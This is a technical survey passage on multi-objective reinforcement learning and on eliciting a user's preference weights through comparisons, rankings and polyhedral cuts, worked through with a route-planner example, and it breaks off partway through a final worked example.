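Yang and colleagues trained a single neural network that takes the weights as input. Given a state s, an action a and a weight vector w, it estimates the value vector Q(s, a, w). The system then picks the action with the highest weighted sum. This *weight-conditioned* policy can serve a new user without further training.

The network learns by practising with randomly drawn weights. After a step with reward vector r that leads to state s′, the method moves the estimate towards

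r + γ Q(s′, a*, w*)

where a* and w* are the action and weight vector that give the highest weighted sum under the user's weights w. A simpler method would search only over actions and keep w* equal to w. Searching over both lets the network share discoveries. If it found a good back road while practising with the cautious driver's weights, it can use that road immediately for the retired traveller.

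They tested this on a game in which the system walks down a branching tree to pick a fruit, with six nutrients as objectives. Each of the 64 fruits was the best choice for some weighting of the nutrients. Their method scored 0.987 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of the best fruits a method finds with how few others it returns, compared with 0.914 for the simpler update. Both did worse with 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, their method roughly doubled the average utility.

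Later methods address weaknesses of using a single network, which may, for example, behave too similarly for different users. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that generates the parameters of a separate policy network for each weight vector. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) trains a small group of weight-conditioned policies instead of one.

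Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that objectives pulled the network in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps on robot control tasks. Much of the learning signal cancels out if a method adds up the objectives first. Their algorithm, D³PO, therefore limits the size of each objective's update separately before weighting and adding the updates. It also penalises the network unless its behaviour changes in proportion to the weights.

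Weighted sums have a further problem, which is that a tiny change in the weights can switch the policy completely. In the two-objective route example, raising the weight on time from 0.79 to 0.81 moves the traveller from the motorway to the toll road. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum with a smooth version of the Chebyshev formula:

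u(V) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ)

Here z is the ideal point, and a smaller τ brings the formula closer to the ordinary Chebyshev distance. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each vector of positive weights has exactly one best value vector, and that this value vector changes gradually with the weights as long as no weight gets too close to zero. As with the ordinary formula, every point on the Pareto front is best for some choice of weights. The proof allows policies to randomise, so they can also achieve results between those of the motorway and the toll road.

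### Results with many objectives

Researchers usually judge a set of policies by its *hypervolume*, the volume of all score combinations that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. They also use *expected utility*, the average utility over randomly drawn weights. Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight tasks. Their own method had the best average rank for hypervolume, 1.75, compared with 3.75 for the best method from other researchers. For expected utility, the ranks were 3.12 and 3.38, a difference within the margin of error. Their method therefore covers more of the front, but it is unclear whether it is better for a typical user whose preferences are a weighted sum.

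Park and Sung (2025) report in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms deal with only two to four objectives. Their method compresses the reward vector during training and is designed to keep the resulting policies Pareto-optimal. It clearly outperformed earlier methods that compress rewards during training, including in a task with sixteen objectives.

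Ambadkar and colleagues tested their method on up to nine objectives. They report that it achieved higher hypervolume and expected utility than earlier methods, including collections of 200 networks, while using up to 99% fewer parameters. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) cut training time by running many simulations in parallel on graphics processors. It approximated Pareto sets within minutes, 26 to 271 times faster than older methods on ordinary processors, and trained a simulated humanoid robot on six objectives, including smoothness, efficiency and arm swinging.

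A task with many objectives may have only a few distinct kinds. *C-MORL* (2024) describes a building-heating task with nine objectives, which are three quantities (energy cost, comfortable temperatures and steady power use) measured separately on each of three floors. If a user cares equally about every floor, the system has to learn only two ratios between the user's weights instead of eight.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *GraphAllocBench*, a set of test problems in which a simulated city divides resources among competing demands. They point out that a policy can have a high hypervolume even if it often gives poor results for individual weight vectors, because the good results make up for the bad ones. They therefore also measure the proportion of results that no other result dominates, and how well the results follow the weights. A network designed for graphs covered more of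 the Pareto front on large problems, but its results followed the weights less well.

Testing becomes harder with more objectives. Jiang and colleagues note that hypervolume becomes slow to compute, and with 20 objectives, checking every weight vector in steps of 0.1 would take 20 million trials.

### How much data the environment has to provide

Training also requires data about how the environment behaves. In November 2026, Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, determined how this requirement grows with the number of objectives. The planner collects data once, and must then be able to produce a nearly optimal policy for any weights. The number of samples it needs is of the order of

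(S A H³ / ε²) × min{S, log(ek)}

S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε the largest acceptable loss of utility. H = 1/(1−γ) measures how far ahead the planner looks. The formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms of S, A, H and 1/ε. Earlier bounds for this setting grew in proportion to k.

The natural logarithm of ek is 1 + log k, which is 1.7 for two objectives, 3.3 for ten and 4.0 for twenty. Going from two objectives to twenty multiplies this factor by only 2.4. The growth stops when log(ek) reaches the number of states. That takes about 8,100 objectives with ten states and about 10⁴³ with 100 states, so the limit matters only for very small problems.

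The result depends on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and utility is a weighted sum with non-negative weights that sum to 1.
- The planner knows the reward of every action in every state for all k objectives, and each reward is between 0 and 1. It doesn't know how actions change the state.
- A simulator lets the planner try any action in any state, as often as it likes.

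For the route planner, this means that the toll and comfort of every road are known in advance and only how traffic develops has to be learned. With high probability, the guarantee holds for all weights and starting states at once.

Wang's method tries every action in every state equally often and uses the results to estimate how the environment behaves. When a user supplies weights, the method computes a policy in this estimated model. The hard part is proving that the estimate is good enough for infinitely many weight vectors at once.

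The proof first replaces the possible weighted sums with a finite number of averages. Suppose we draw objectives at random, with the weights as probabilities, and average their reward tables. With enough draws, the average is close to the weighted sum for every state and action. If there are 250 combinations of state and action, 346 draws are enough for some average to be within 0.1 everywhere, regardless of the number of objectives, k. With n draws there are at most kⁿ different averages, and the number of samples needed to be right about all of them grows with the logarithm of that count, n log k.

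Getting the averages close enough in one step would take so many draws that the bound would be much too large. Wang instead uses *chaining*, which moves from coarse averages to finer ones. There are many more fine averages to check, but this is balanced by the fact that each differs only slightly from a coarser one, which makes the effect of the difference easier to estimate. The limit at S comes from a separate argument. Whatever the rewards, the best achievable utilities, one for each state, form a list of S numbers, so the proof can cover all such lists instead.

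Wang shows that no method can do much better by constructing problems with d possible outcomes whose probabilities are unknown. Each of the 2ᵈ sets of outcomes has an objective that rewards the outcomes in that set. A planner that can handle any weighting of the objectives must have learned about all d outcomes, and d is the base-2 logarithm of the number of objectives.

The number of answers needed from the person, by contrast, grows at least in proportion to k. By the earlier count, going from two objectives to twenty raises it from 4 to 76, assuming the answers contain no errors. One observation of how traffic develops helps the planner predict all k scores, since it already knows the rewards, but that observation doesn't show how much a traveller cares about comfort. With many objectives, the planner may therefore run out of the traveller's time before it runs out of simulator time. However,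 Wang doesn't count computation, and the planner would need more data if it also had to learn the rewards.

### Inferring weights from a reward after training

Once a system has a weight-conditioned policy, it can try different weights and see which ones please the user. Yang and colleagues did an early version of this in 2019. After training, they gave their system a new task in which its only reward was a single number calculated with hidden weights. The system kept its network fixed, drew weight vectors at random around a current guess, and acted according to each one. It then moved the guess towards the weights that had earned more reward.

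In the fruit game, all the hidden weight was on one of the six nutrients. After 15 episodes, the system gave protein a weight of 0.96 when only protein counted, and vitamins 0.75 when only vitamins counted. It did worse in Super Mario, where after 100 episodes it gave the largest weight to the correct objective in only three of the five variants. When only speed counted, for example, it gave the most weight to staying alive.

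These tests were easy because all the hidden weight was on one objective, which left only five or six possibilities, and because the rewards came from a program and contained no human error. If the system had also recorded the reward vectors, it could have calculated any weights in the fruit game from the exact totals of six sufficiently different episodes. A person replacing the program would have to rate every episode, including those in which the system tried weights far from their own.

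Later research has greatly improved the weight-conditioned policies that this method relies on. Kubo et al. and Ambadkar et al. test their policies with weights they supply themselves, so their results show how well a policy performs when the weights are known, but not how easily a system can find a user's weights. After training, Zintgraf et al. learn the utility function from comparisons instead of a numerical reward.

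### Asking during training

Zeng (2025), in *Learning a Policy from User Preferences*, a master's thesis, tested whether questions during training can save computation. The algorithm trains several policies with different weights. In each round, the user picks a favourite from the policies that no other dominates. The algorithm then continues only with policies that score at least

z − δ√|z|

on every objective, where z is the favourite's score and δ sets how much worse a policy may be. As the favourite improves, these minimum scores rise and the search narrows.

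Zeng compared this with the same algorithm without a user. The tasks were to drive a car up a hill with little time and fuel, and to make a simulated cheetah run fast with little effort. A program played the user and always picked the policy closest to a target. The table shows how many of five runs reached the target within the step limit:

| Task | Target | With simulated user | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
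| Car | Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Car | Mostly time | 5 | 0 |
| Car | Mostly fuel | 5 | 3 |
| Cheetah | Balanced | 3 | 5 |
| Cheetah | Mostly speed | 1 | 4 |
| Cheetah | Mostly low effort | 5 | 1 |

The simulated user helped most when the target strongly favoured one objective, because the algorithm didn't spend time on policies at the other end of the front. For balanced targets, it was a disadvantage. Even with the car, where all runs succeeded, the interactive version took about 2.4 million steps instead of 2.0 million. Zeng's explanation is that a policy can become balanced by improving first on one objective and then on the other, but the minimum scores prevent this. On the cheetah task, the algorithm often got stuck while the simulated user kept picking the same policy.

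A real person might notice the lack of progress and choose something else, but might also get tired. The interactive runs took between 11 and 79 minutes on average, and the user would have to stay available throughout. Zeng tested only two objectives. With ten, a policy would have to meet ten minimum scores, which could block more detours.

The thesis also tested E-NAUTILUS, which asks the user for preferences in rounds after training. It starts from poor scores on all objectives and shows the user three possible improvements. The user picks one, and the next three options improve on that choice, until the user arrives at a real policy. The user never has to give up anything already gained, which makes the trade-offs easier to accept, and doesn't have to wait for training between questions. Neither E-NAUTILUS nor the interactive version was consistently better, though for balanced preferences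 on the cheetah task, policies chosen after training generally dominated those from the interactive version.

Zeng expects algorithms without a user will usually produce better policies or train faster. Zeng suggests interrupting people less often by predicting their preferences or scheduling questions more carefully.

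## Choosing the form of question and the next question

To interrupt a traveller as rarely as possible, a route planner must choose the form of each question, such as a comparison or a ranking, and then the routes to include in it.

### How much each form can reveal

The number of possible answers limits how much the planner can learn from one question:

| Question | Possible answers | Most information (bits) |
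|---|---|---|
| Which of two routes is better? | 2 | 1 |
| Which of five routes is best? | 5 | 2.3 |
| Where does a tenth route belong in a ranking of nine? | 10 | 3.3 |
| Which of ten routes is best, and which of the others are good or bad? | 5,120 | 12.3 |
| How do ten routes rank from best to worst? | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

Asking people to choose from five options instead of two gives them more to read, but it can reduce the number of questions needed. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) simulated people whose tastes came from real film ratings. Their best methods cut regret to a tenth of its initial level after five or six choices between two films, or after three or four choices among five films.

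Asking for a ranking also requires fewer questions, partly because the person compares the options mentally. No procedure can guarantee a correct ranking of ten routes with fewer than 22 comparisons, whether the planner asks for them one at a time or the traveller makes them silently.

### Rankings against pairwise comparisons

Zintgraf and colleagues tested four forms of question. In the pairwise form, the person compares two options, then compares the winner with a new option, and so on. In the ranking form, the person inserts each new option into a ranked list of the earlier ones. In clustering, the person picks a favourite and sorts the rest into groups. In top-rank, the person ranks the best few options and leaves the others in one group.

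The Gaussian process in their system gives every option an estimated utility and a margin of uncertainty. After each answer, it selects the option with the highest *expected improvement*:

E[max(0, u(V) − u*)]

Here u* is the utility of the best option so far. An option can score well because its estimated utility is high, or because the estimate is so uncertain that the option might turn out to be excellent. The system considers only achievable options, since impossible ones could raise false hopes.

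Two changes made the model favour higher scores, and combining them worked best. The first was to start the model from an equally weighted sum of the objectives, instead of treating all options as equally good. This helped with the first few questions but later hindered the model, so it was removed after five questions. The second was to give the model comparisons that the user never saw, in which each option lost to an imaginary one with the best value on every objective and beat one with the worst.

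Zintgraf and colleagues tested the forms on simulated users with five objectives, whose utility was a weighted sum of S-shaped or cubic curves. Over 100 runs, the pairwise form did worst. It found good options more slowly and levelled off at a lower utility, especially when the users made large errors. Ranking generally did best, though with large errors its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant. They think rankings give the model more information about the whole utility function. In the pairwise form, an option that loses a comparison drops out, so the model learns little about how the losing options compare with each other.

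The simulation also favoured rankings in a way that may not carry over to people. The simulated users judged every option again in each round, with new random errors, so the system received repeated measurements of the early options. A real person would probably keep most of the list as it was and only decide where to put the new option.

In the next test, 50 people recruited online looked for the best of 50 job offers described by salary, days of work from home and length of probation. They answered on behalf of a fictional person whose preferences they had read about. In the one minute allowed for each form of question, they answered about 15 pairwise questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. All three forms reached similar utility. Most people found the effort acceptable. They felt best understood with pairwise questions, but more of them preferred ranking for a real decision,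 and clustering was the least popular.

The third test took place at the city of Amsterdam, which uses simulation software to choose settings for traffic lights. The researchers simulated two hours of rush hour in a busy area under 256 settings. They judged each setting on 11 objectives, which covered delays and queues for different directions and kinds of traffic. After they removed the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two of the city's traffic experts searched these for the best one and stopped when they were satisfied:

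| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First form used | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise questions | 22 | 20 |
| Time for pairwise (min:sec) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Ranking questions | 8 | 12 |
| Time for ranking (min:sec) | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Both experts preferred ranking because it made options easier to compare. They needed about half as many questions with ranking as with pairwise questions, but together they spent more time on it (7:57 versus 6:43). Each was faster in the second session, whichever form of question it used, so familiarity with the settings probably affected their speed more than the form did.

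The two experts chose the same setting when they ranked options but different settings when they answered pairwise questions. Ranking may be more reliable, but with two people and no record of their true utilities, the difference could also be chance. The study does show that people can search among options with 11 objectives in a few minutes.

### Questions about only some objectives

A planner with ten objectives can leave most of them out of a question. It might ask whether the traveller prefers a route that scores two points better on time or one that scores three points better on safety, all else equal. Vendrov and colleagues call this a *partial comparison*. If utility is a weighted sum, the unmentioned objectives cancel out, and the answer depends only on the weights for time and safety.

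Vendrov and colleagues recommend such questions for voice conversations, for products with dozens of attributes, and for options the person doesn't know well, such as unseen films. They described 10,307 films by 100 tags and looked for the most useful first question. With one tag per film and few films per question, their method found questions nearly as useful as the best possible one. A simpler method that added one tag at a time did better with several tags per film and more films per question. They measured only how useful the questions would be to the system. They noted that a film's fans probably wouldn't describe it with some of the most informative tags, such as "predictable".

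Unlike attribute overlap, a partial comparison hides the equal scores, so people may guess at them despite the words "all else equal".

A planner can also ask about one objective at a time, such as which of two roads is more comfortable. *Crowdsourcing Pareto-Optimal Object Finding by Pairwise Comparisons* (Asudeh, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) uses such questions to compare films by story, music and acting, which have no obvious numerical score. Several people answer each question. If too few agree on a winner, the system treats the crowd as indifferent between the two films on that criterion. The answers give a partial order for each criterion, and together these orders determine which films no other film dominates.

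Asking about every pair is expensive. With n options and k criteria, it takes

k × n(n−1)/2

questions, which is 10 × 190 = 1,900 for 20 options and 10 criteria. In the worst case, when all options are indifferent on every criterion, no method can skip any of them. In practice, Asudeh and colleagues needed far fewer, because one dominating option is enough to rule out a film and its other comparisons no longer matter.

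But even all 1,900 answers would not reveal any of the weights. The commuter and the cautious driver agree that the toll road is faster and the back roads are safer, so they would answer every one-objective question identically, yet they want different routes because they weigh speed and safety differently. Such questions can fill in missing scores for objectives like comfort or scenery. To learn how much comfort is worth in minutes, the planner has to ask the traveller to choose between a more comfortable route and a faster one.

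The same limit applies when people rank the objectives themselves by importance. The ranking doesn't show whether safety matters slightly more than cost or a hundred times as much. It is still an efficient way to start, because a full ranking of 20 objectives can carry 61 bits. In *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), a simulated user with 20 objectives named the top 1, 5, 10 or all 20. The longer the list, the faster the system learned and the lower its regret.

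### Asking for the exchange rate directly

An *indifference adjustment* asks how much one score would have to change to make two options equally good. The planner could ask the commuter how many points cheaper the motorway would have to be to match the toll road. The toll road is ahead by 0.3 and each point of cost is worth 0.2, so the answer is 1.5 points. A comparison would have given the planner an inequality, but now it has an equation:

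w₁ + 2w₂ − 4w₃ + 2w₄ = 1.5w₃

With exact answers, k−1 suitable questions of this kind determine all the weights.

*QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) cites an experiment with 83 roofing professionals in which adjustments took only about 15% more time and effort than comparisons. The paper's system chooses the question that is expected to provide the most information for the time and effort it takes. If an adjustment takes 15% more time and effort, it is the better choice when it is expected to provide at least 15% more information than a comparison. In simulations, adjustments made up 20% of the system's questions on an easy test problem and 35% on a hard one. On the hard problems, the system's regret was about 25% lower than that of the baselines.

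The simulated users made errors of the same size in every adjustment. Real errors may be larger when the objective has a small weight, because the person then has to imagine a large change. For someone who gives comfort a weight of 0.01, the motorway would need 30 more points of comfort on a ten-point scale.

### Pairs that waste an answer

Many systems use little more than simple rules to select which options to ask about. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews methods that search for good options by simulated evolution and consult a person during the search. Only two of these methods select questions using uncertainty about the person's preferences. The others pick options at random, show a varied sample, or always ask about the current favourite, which can leave the search stuck near a mediocre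 option.

Some pairs provide no information. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, wanted to learn which explanations of a sudoku move people find easiest to follow. Their objectives included the number of filled cells and the number of rules an explanation used. The standard method paired the best explanation under the current weights with another good but different one. After a few rounds, the first explanation often dominated the second, so the system could have predicted the answer.

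They therefore required the second explanation to be better on at least one objective. They also steered the differences towards certain objectives by giving each one a priority:

qᵢ + 2√(log Q / Nᵢ)

Q is the number of questions so far, Nᵢ is the number in which the options differed on objective i, and qᵢ is the share of those Nᵢ questions in which the person chose the option that was better on that objective. After 20 questions, the second term gives a bonus of 2.4 to an objective on which the options have differed only twice, and 0.9 to one on which they have differed 16 times. This bonus keeps the system from concentrating on the objectives that seemed important early on. The combined method led to better explanations than the standard one, both with simulated users and with real people.

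### Cutting the set of possible weights

Suppose the planner considers only time, safety and cost, so k = 3. Since the weights sum to 1, w₃ is 1 − w₁ − w₂, and every possible weight vector is a point in a triangle with corners at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each error-free comparison cuts the triangle along a straight line and rules out the weights on one side of the line. A line through the centre rules out about half the triangle, whatever the answer.

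A traveller gives speed, safety and cost weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The triangle of possible weights has its centre of gravity at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The planner offers two routes at the same cost, one a point faster and the other a point safer. The line w₁ = w₂ divides the weights that favour each route, and it passes through the centre. The traveller takes the safer route, so w₂ is greater than w₁. Half of the triangle remains, with corners at (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its centre of gravity is the average of these corners, (1/6, 1/2, 1/3).

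The planner now has many ways to cut through this new centre. It could ask about time and safety again, with three points of time against one point of safety. The dividing line 3w₁ = w₂ halves the remaining area exactly. The traveller takes the faster route, because 3w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is only 0.5.

Or the planner could offer a route that is two points cheaper against one that is a point faster and a point safer. The dividing line is 2w₃ = w₁ + w₂, which is the same as w₃ = 1/3. The traveller takes the faster and safer route, because 0.7 is more than 0.6. The table shows which weights remain possible:

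| | Time | Safety | Cost | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first answer | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% |
| Then time against safety again | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 1 | 25% |
| Or cost against the other two | 0 to 0.5 | 0.33 to 1 | 0 to 0.33 | 28% |

The repeated question removes slightly more area but does not narrow the range of the weight on cost. Its line is at an angle of only 27° to the first, so it leaves a long, thin triangle. The other question's line is at a right angle to the first and narrows the range for cost to a third. A small area can therefore be misleading, because weights that are far apart may still fit all the answers.

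### Orthogonal cuts

In 2004, Olivier Toubia and colleagues turned this kind of cutting into the *polyhedral method*, a practical tool for market research. A polyhedron generalizes the triangle to any number of objectives. The method fits an ellipsoid around the remaining polyhedron and finds its longest axis. It then selects two products that would appeal to people at opposite ends of this axis, so that the answer cuts the axis roughly in half. The method works well in practice, but the available products may not produce the intended cut, and successive cuts can be nearly parallel.

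Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, reverse the order. They choose the cuts first and then construct questions to produce them. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the smallest ball that contains all the remaining weight vectors, and take its centre c.
2. Choose k−1 directions at right angles to each other.
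3. For each direction α, ask a question that cuts through c at a right angle to α.
4. Keep the part that fits all k−1 answers, and start again.

The question in the third step follows from a short formula. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two options on objective i. Then

d_k = −(α₁c₁ + … + α_{k−1}c_{k−1})

dᵢ = αᵢ + d_k for the other objectives

For the second cut in the example, α is (1, 1) and the centre has w₁ = 1/6 and w₂ = 1/2, so the differences are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. Multiplying them by three gives the question above, in which one route is a point faster and a point safer but two points more expensive.

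Wei and colleagues prove that after m rounds, no two of the remaining weight vectors are further apart than

2r₀ (1 − 1/(k−1))^(m/2)

where r₀ is the radius of the ball at the start. The guarantee weakens quickly with k, because each round takes more questions and shrinks the ball by a smaller fraction. Perpendicular cuts through a ball leave a piece with k−1 tips, and the smallest ball that holds all the tips is only slightly smaller than the original. For k = 10, its radius is still 94% as large.

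| Objectives (k) | Questions per round | Questions that guarantee half the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 9 | 108 |
| 20 | 19 | 494 |

The last column grows roughly with the square of k. The earlier method, which halved each ratio's range separately, needed only k−1 answers to halve them all, but it started from a box whose sides lined up with the cuts. The new guarantee requires more answers because it covers any starting shape, including the worst one.

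Actual performance can be much better than the guarantee. In their example with three objectives, the first round reduced the radius from 0.71 to about 0.45, while the guarantee was 0.50. They also simulated 100 buyers of wireless headsets with four attributes, including price and battery life. Finding out whether each attribute made the headset more or less attractive took about 10 questions, while the guaranteed maximum was 39. The new method generally had lower regret than the old one, and its results varied less across buyers. But the test was easy because the buyers had similar tastes and never made a mistake. The results also have little bearing on the route planner, where it is already known that every traveller wants higher scores.

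Orthogonal cuts also make questions harder for people. The formula usually produces options that differ on all k objectives, and people answer less consistently when more attributes differ. The options are invented, so a traveller may have to choose between impossible routes. A planner could use only directions that involve two or three objectives, but then it could not always cut through the centre.

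### Choosing the most informative question

If the planner has a probability for every weight vector, it can calculate how much it expects to learn from a question:

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is the uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The second measures how hard it would be to predict if the planner knew the person's weights, which would still leave some uncertainty because people answer inconsistently. A good question has an answer that is uncertain only because the planner doesn't know the weights.

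Suppose a traveller is equally likely to be the commuter, the cautious driver or the student. If travellers never made mistakes, comparing the toll road with the motorway would single out the student, and comparing the motorway with the back roads would single out the cautious driver. Each answer would give 0.92 bits of information on average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first question gives only 0.04 bits and the second 0.20. The first gives less because most travellers value the toll road and the motorway almost equally.

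*Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies the same measure to people who fall into a few types but differ within each type. It combines the information a question would give about a person's type with the information it would give about their individual weights.

But not all information helps the planner choose a route. The *expected value of information* measures how much an answer would improve the recommendation. With the same three types, the best choice before any question is the motorway, with an average utility of 6.03. If travellers again make no mistakes, comparing the motorway with the back roads lets the planner send the cautious driver along the back roads and the other two along the motorway, for an average of 6.53. Comparing the toll road with the motorway lets the planner give the student the motorway,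 but it has to treat the other two alike, so the average rises only to 6.17. Both questions provide 0.92 bits of information, but the first is worth 0.50 points of utility and the second 0.13.

This measure takes a lot of computation because the planner has to find the best recommendation after every possible answer to every possible question. In tests by Vendrov and colleagues, searching every pair of films in a set of 1,682 took more than a day. Their method instead treats options as points that can move freely, adjusts them step by step to raise the expected value, and then replaces them with real options. It took about three seconds per question with a million books.

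Looking only one question ahead also has a drawback. With the films, the full search reduced regret the most over the first two questions but then lost its lead.

### Choosing by regret

A more cautious planner considers the most utility that the traveller could lose. In the example with three objectives, four corners bound the weights that remain after the perpendicular cut. Leaving out comfort, the routes have these utilities there:

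| Weights (time, safety, cost) | Toll road | Motorway | Back roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

The largest possible loss always occurs at a corner, so checking these four is enough. The largest loss is 2.3 for the toll road, 3.0 for the motorway and 2.0 for the back roads. The back roads are therefore the safest recommendation for now. Their worst case is the third corner, where the toll road would be better by 2.0.

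Under the *current solution strategy*, the planner asks the traveller to compare the safest recommendation with its strongest challenger, here the back roads and the toll road. This traveller prefers the back roads, by 6.4 to 5.4. That answer rules out the third corner and reduces the largest possible loss from 2.0 to 0.07. After three answers, the planner can confidently recommend the back roads, although the weight on safety could still be anything from a third to 1.

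*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) uses this strategy with probabilities. For each pair of options, it averages the possible loss over the likely weights instead of taking the largest loss. The paper applies this to problems where each option is a combination, such as a selection from 100 items that must stay within a weight limit. One such problem has about 2⁹⁹ possible selections, so listing all the challengers is impossible. The algorithm instead starts with a few and adds the strongest missing challenger until it finds no new one. This took about four seconds per question.

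*Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (Calvo Pascual and Mazurek, 2026) proposes a simpler rule for short lists of options. In each comparison, a person judges how many times better one option is than another. After each answer, the method ranks the options again and pairs the leader with the highest-ranked option it has not yet been compared with.

They prove that the best single question for estimating the difference between two options is to compare those two directly. If a person has compared A with B and B with C, each with an error variance of σ², the estimated difference between A and C has a variance of 2σ². Adding a direct comparison of A and C reduces this to two-thirds of σ², by the same formula that gives the resistance of two resistors in parallel. In their simulations, ranking the options again after each answer helped most when the list was long and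 there were few questions.

### Wrong answers

Exact cuts have no protection against mistakes. If the traveller with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 had accidentally chosen the faster route in the first question, the planner would have permanently discarded the half of the triangle that contains the true weights. If 20% of answers are wrong, the chance of answering all 12 questions for four objectives correctly is only 7%.

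Bayesian methods make the rejected weights less likely instead of impossible. Suppose each half of the triangle starts with a probability of 50%, and the planner assumes that 80% of answers are right. After the mistaken answer, the true half still has a probability of 20%. Two correct answers to the same question would raise it to 80%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, so repeating the question doesn't help with a traveller who consistently overlooks an objective.

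Bourdache and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with an earlier one that makes exact cuts, on 50 packing problems with five objectives and 24% wrong answers. The exact method stopped sooner, but its recommendations never exceeded 94% of the best possible utility, and three-quarters of them were at or below 90%. From the sixth question onwards, the Bayesian method achieved at least 95% in three-quarters of the problems. In these tests, all the hidden weight was on a single objective, so the system had less to find out than it would with most people. The simulated users also made exactly the kind of errors that the Bayesian method assumes.

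Denis Sauré and Juan Pablo Vielma propose a compromise that keeps the geometry of the polyhedral method but replaces the polyhedron with an ellipsoid that probably contains the true weights. The ellipsoid changes shape after each answer, and no answer permanently excludes any weights.

### When to stop asking

Some systems let the user decide when to stop, as in Amsterdam, but this relies on people noticing that a better option might exist. Others ask a fixed number of questions, regardless of how much the planner has already learned.

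Wei and colleagues stop asking questions when the ball around the remaining weights is small enough. This suits a market researcher who wants the weights themselves, but it can make a route planner ask more questions than it needs. In the example with three objectives, the choice of route was almost settled while the range for the safety weight still covered two-thirds of the scale. A limit on regret is better for a planner that only has to recommend a route. Bourdache and colleagues suggest stopping when the expected regret falls below a set percentage of its starting value.

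Another rule, which Vendrov and colleagues mention, is to use the expected value of information to stop when no question is worth the effort of answering. To apply it, the designer has to express the traveller's time in the same units as the quality of a route. The rule can also stop the questions too early if the calculation covers only the next question. A single answer may have no value because it can't change the recommendation by itself, even though two answers together could.

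Calvo Pascual and Mazurek stop asking questions when the probability of a bad choice is low enough. For each challenger, they calculate the probability that it is better than the leader by more than some tolerance, such as 5%. They add these probabilities and stop when the total is at most 10%. If three challengers have probabilities of 5%, 2% and 1%, the total is 8% and the questioning stops. The sum overstates the risk when several challengers are close, so the rule tends to be cautious. The rule remains valid even though earlier answers determine which questions come next.

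In simulations, the method could ask up to two questions per option after an initial set. With a tolerance of 5%, the rule avoided between 11% and 36% of these questions. When the rule ended the questioning, the loss exceeded the tolerance in at most 9.5% of cases, close to the intended limit of 10%. If a traveller makes mistakes more often than the planner assumes, the calculated risk falls too fast and the planner stops asking too soon.

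## A complete procedure for finding one user's best policy

Once the planner has learned something about a traveller's weights, it still has to turn them into a policy. Shao and colleagues describe a procedure that covers both steps and prove a limit on how far the final policy can fall short of the traveller's best one. They assume that utility is a weighted sum and that the planner knows how the environment behaves, so it can calculate the value vector of any policy. The traveller compares two policies at a time, calls them indistinguishable if their utilities differ by ε or less, and otherwise always identifies the better one.

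### A worked example with three objectives

Suppose the planner can choose from four routes. The traveller has weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for safety and 0.2 for cost, and ε is 0.1. The planner knows the scores but not the last column:

| Route | Time | Safety | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Safe | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Cheap | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Ring road | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |

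The planner starts by finding a *benchmark*, a policy to measure the others against. It computes the best policy for each single objective, which gives the fast, safe and cheap routes, and asks the traveller to compare them. The traveller prefers the fast route to both of the others, so it becomes the benchmark.

The benchmark must have a reasonably high utility for the traveller, because the planner will express other utilities as multiples of it. The highest possible utility is a sum of k terms, one for each objective, and no term can exceed its value under the best policy for that objective. At least one of the k candidates therefore has at least 1/k of the highest possible utility. The traveller may overlook small differences between candidates, but if ε is small enough, the benchmark still has at least 1/(2k) of the highest possible utility.

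Next, the planner looks for policies whose value vectors are linearly independent, without asking the traveller anything. It takes directions at right angles to the value vectors it already has and adds the policy whose value vector extends furthest along any of them. For the fast route, two such directions are (1, −4, 0) and (20, 5, −34), each scaled to length 1. The safe route extends furthest along the first, at 5.6, and the cheap route extends furthest along the second, at 6.2, so the planner adds the cheap route. Only one direction is now at right angles to both value vectors. The safe route extends 4.9 along it and the ring road 2.7, so the planner adds the safe route.

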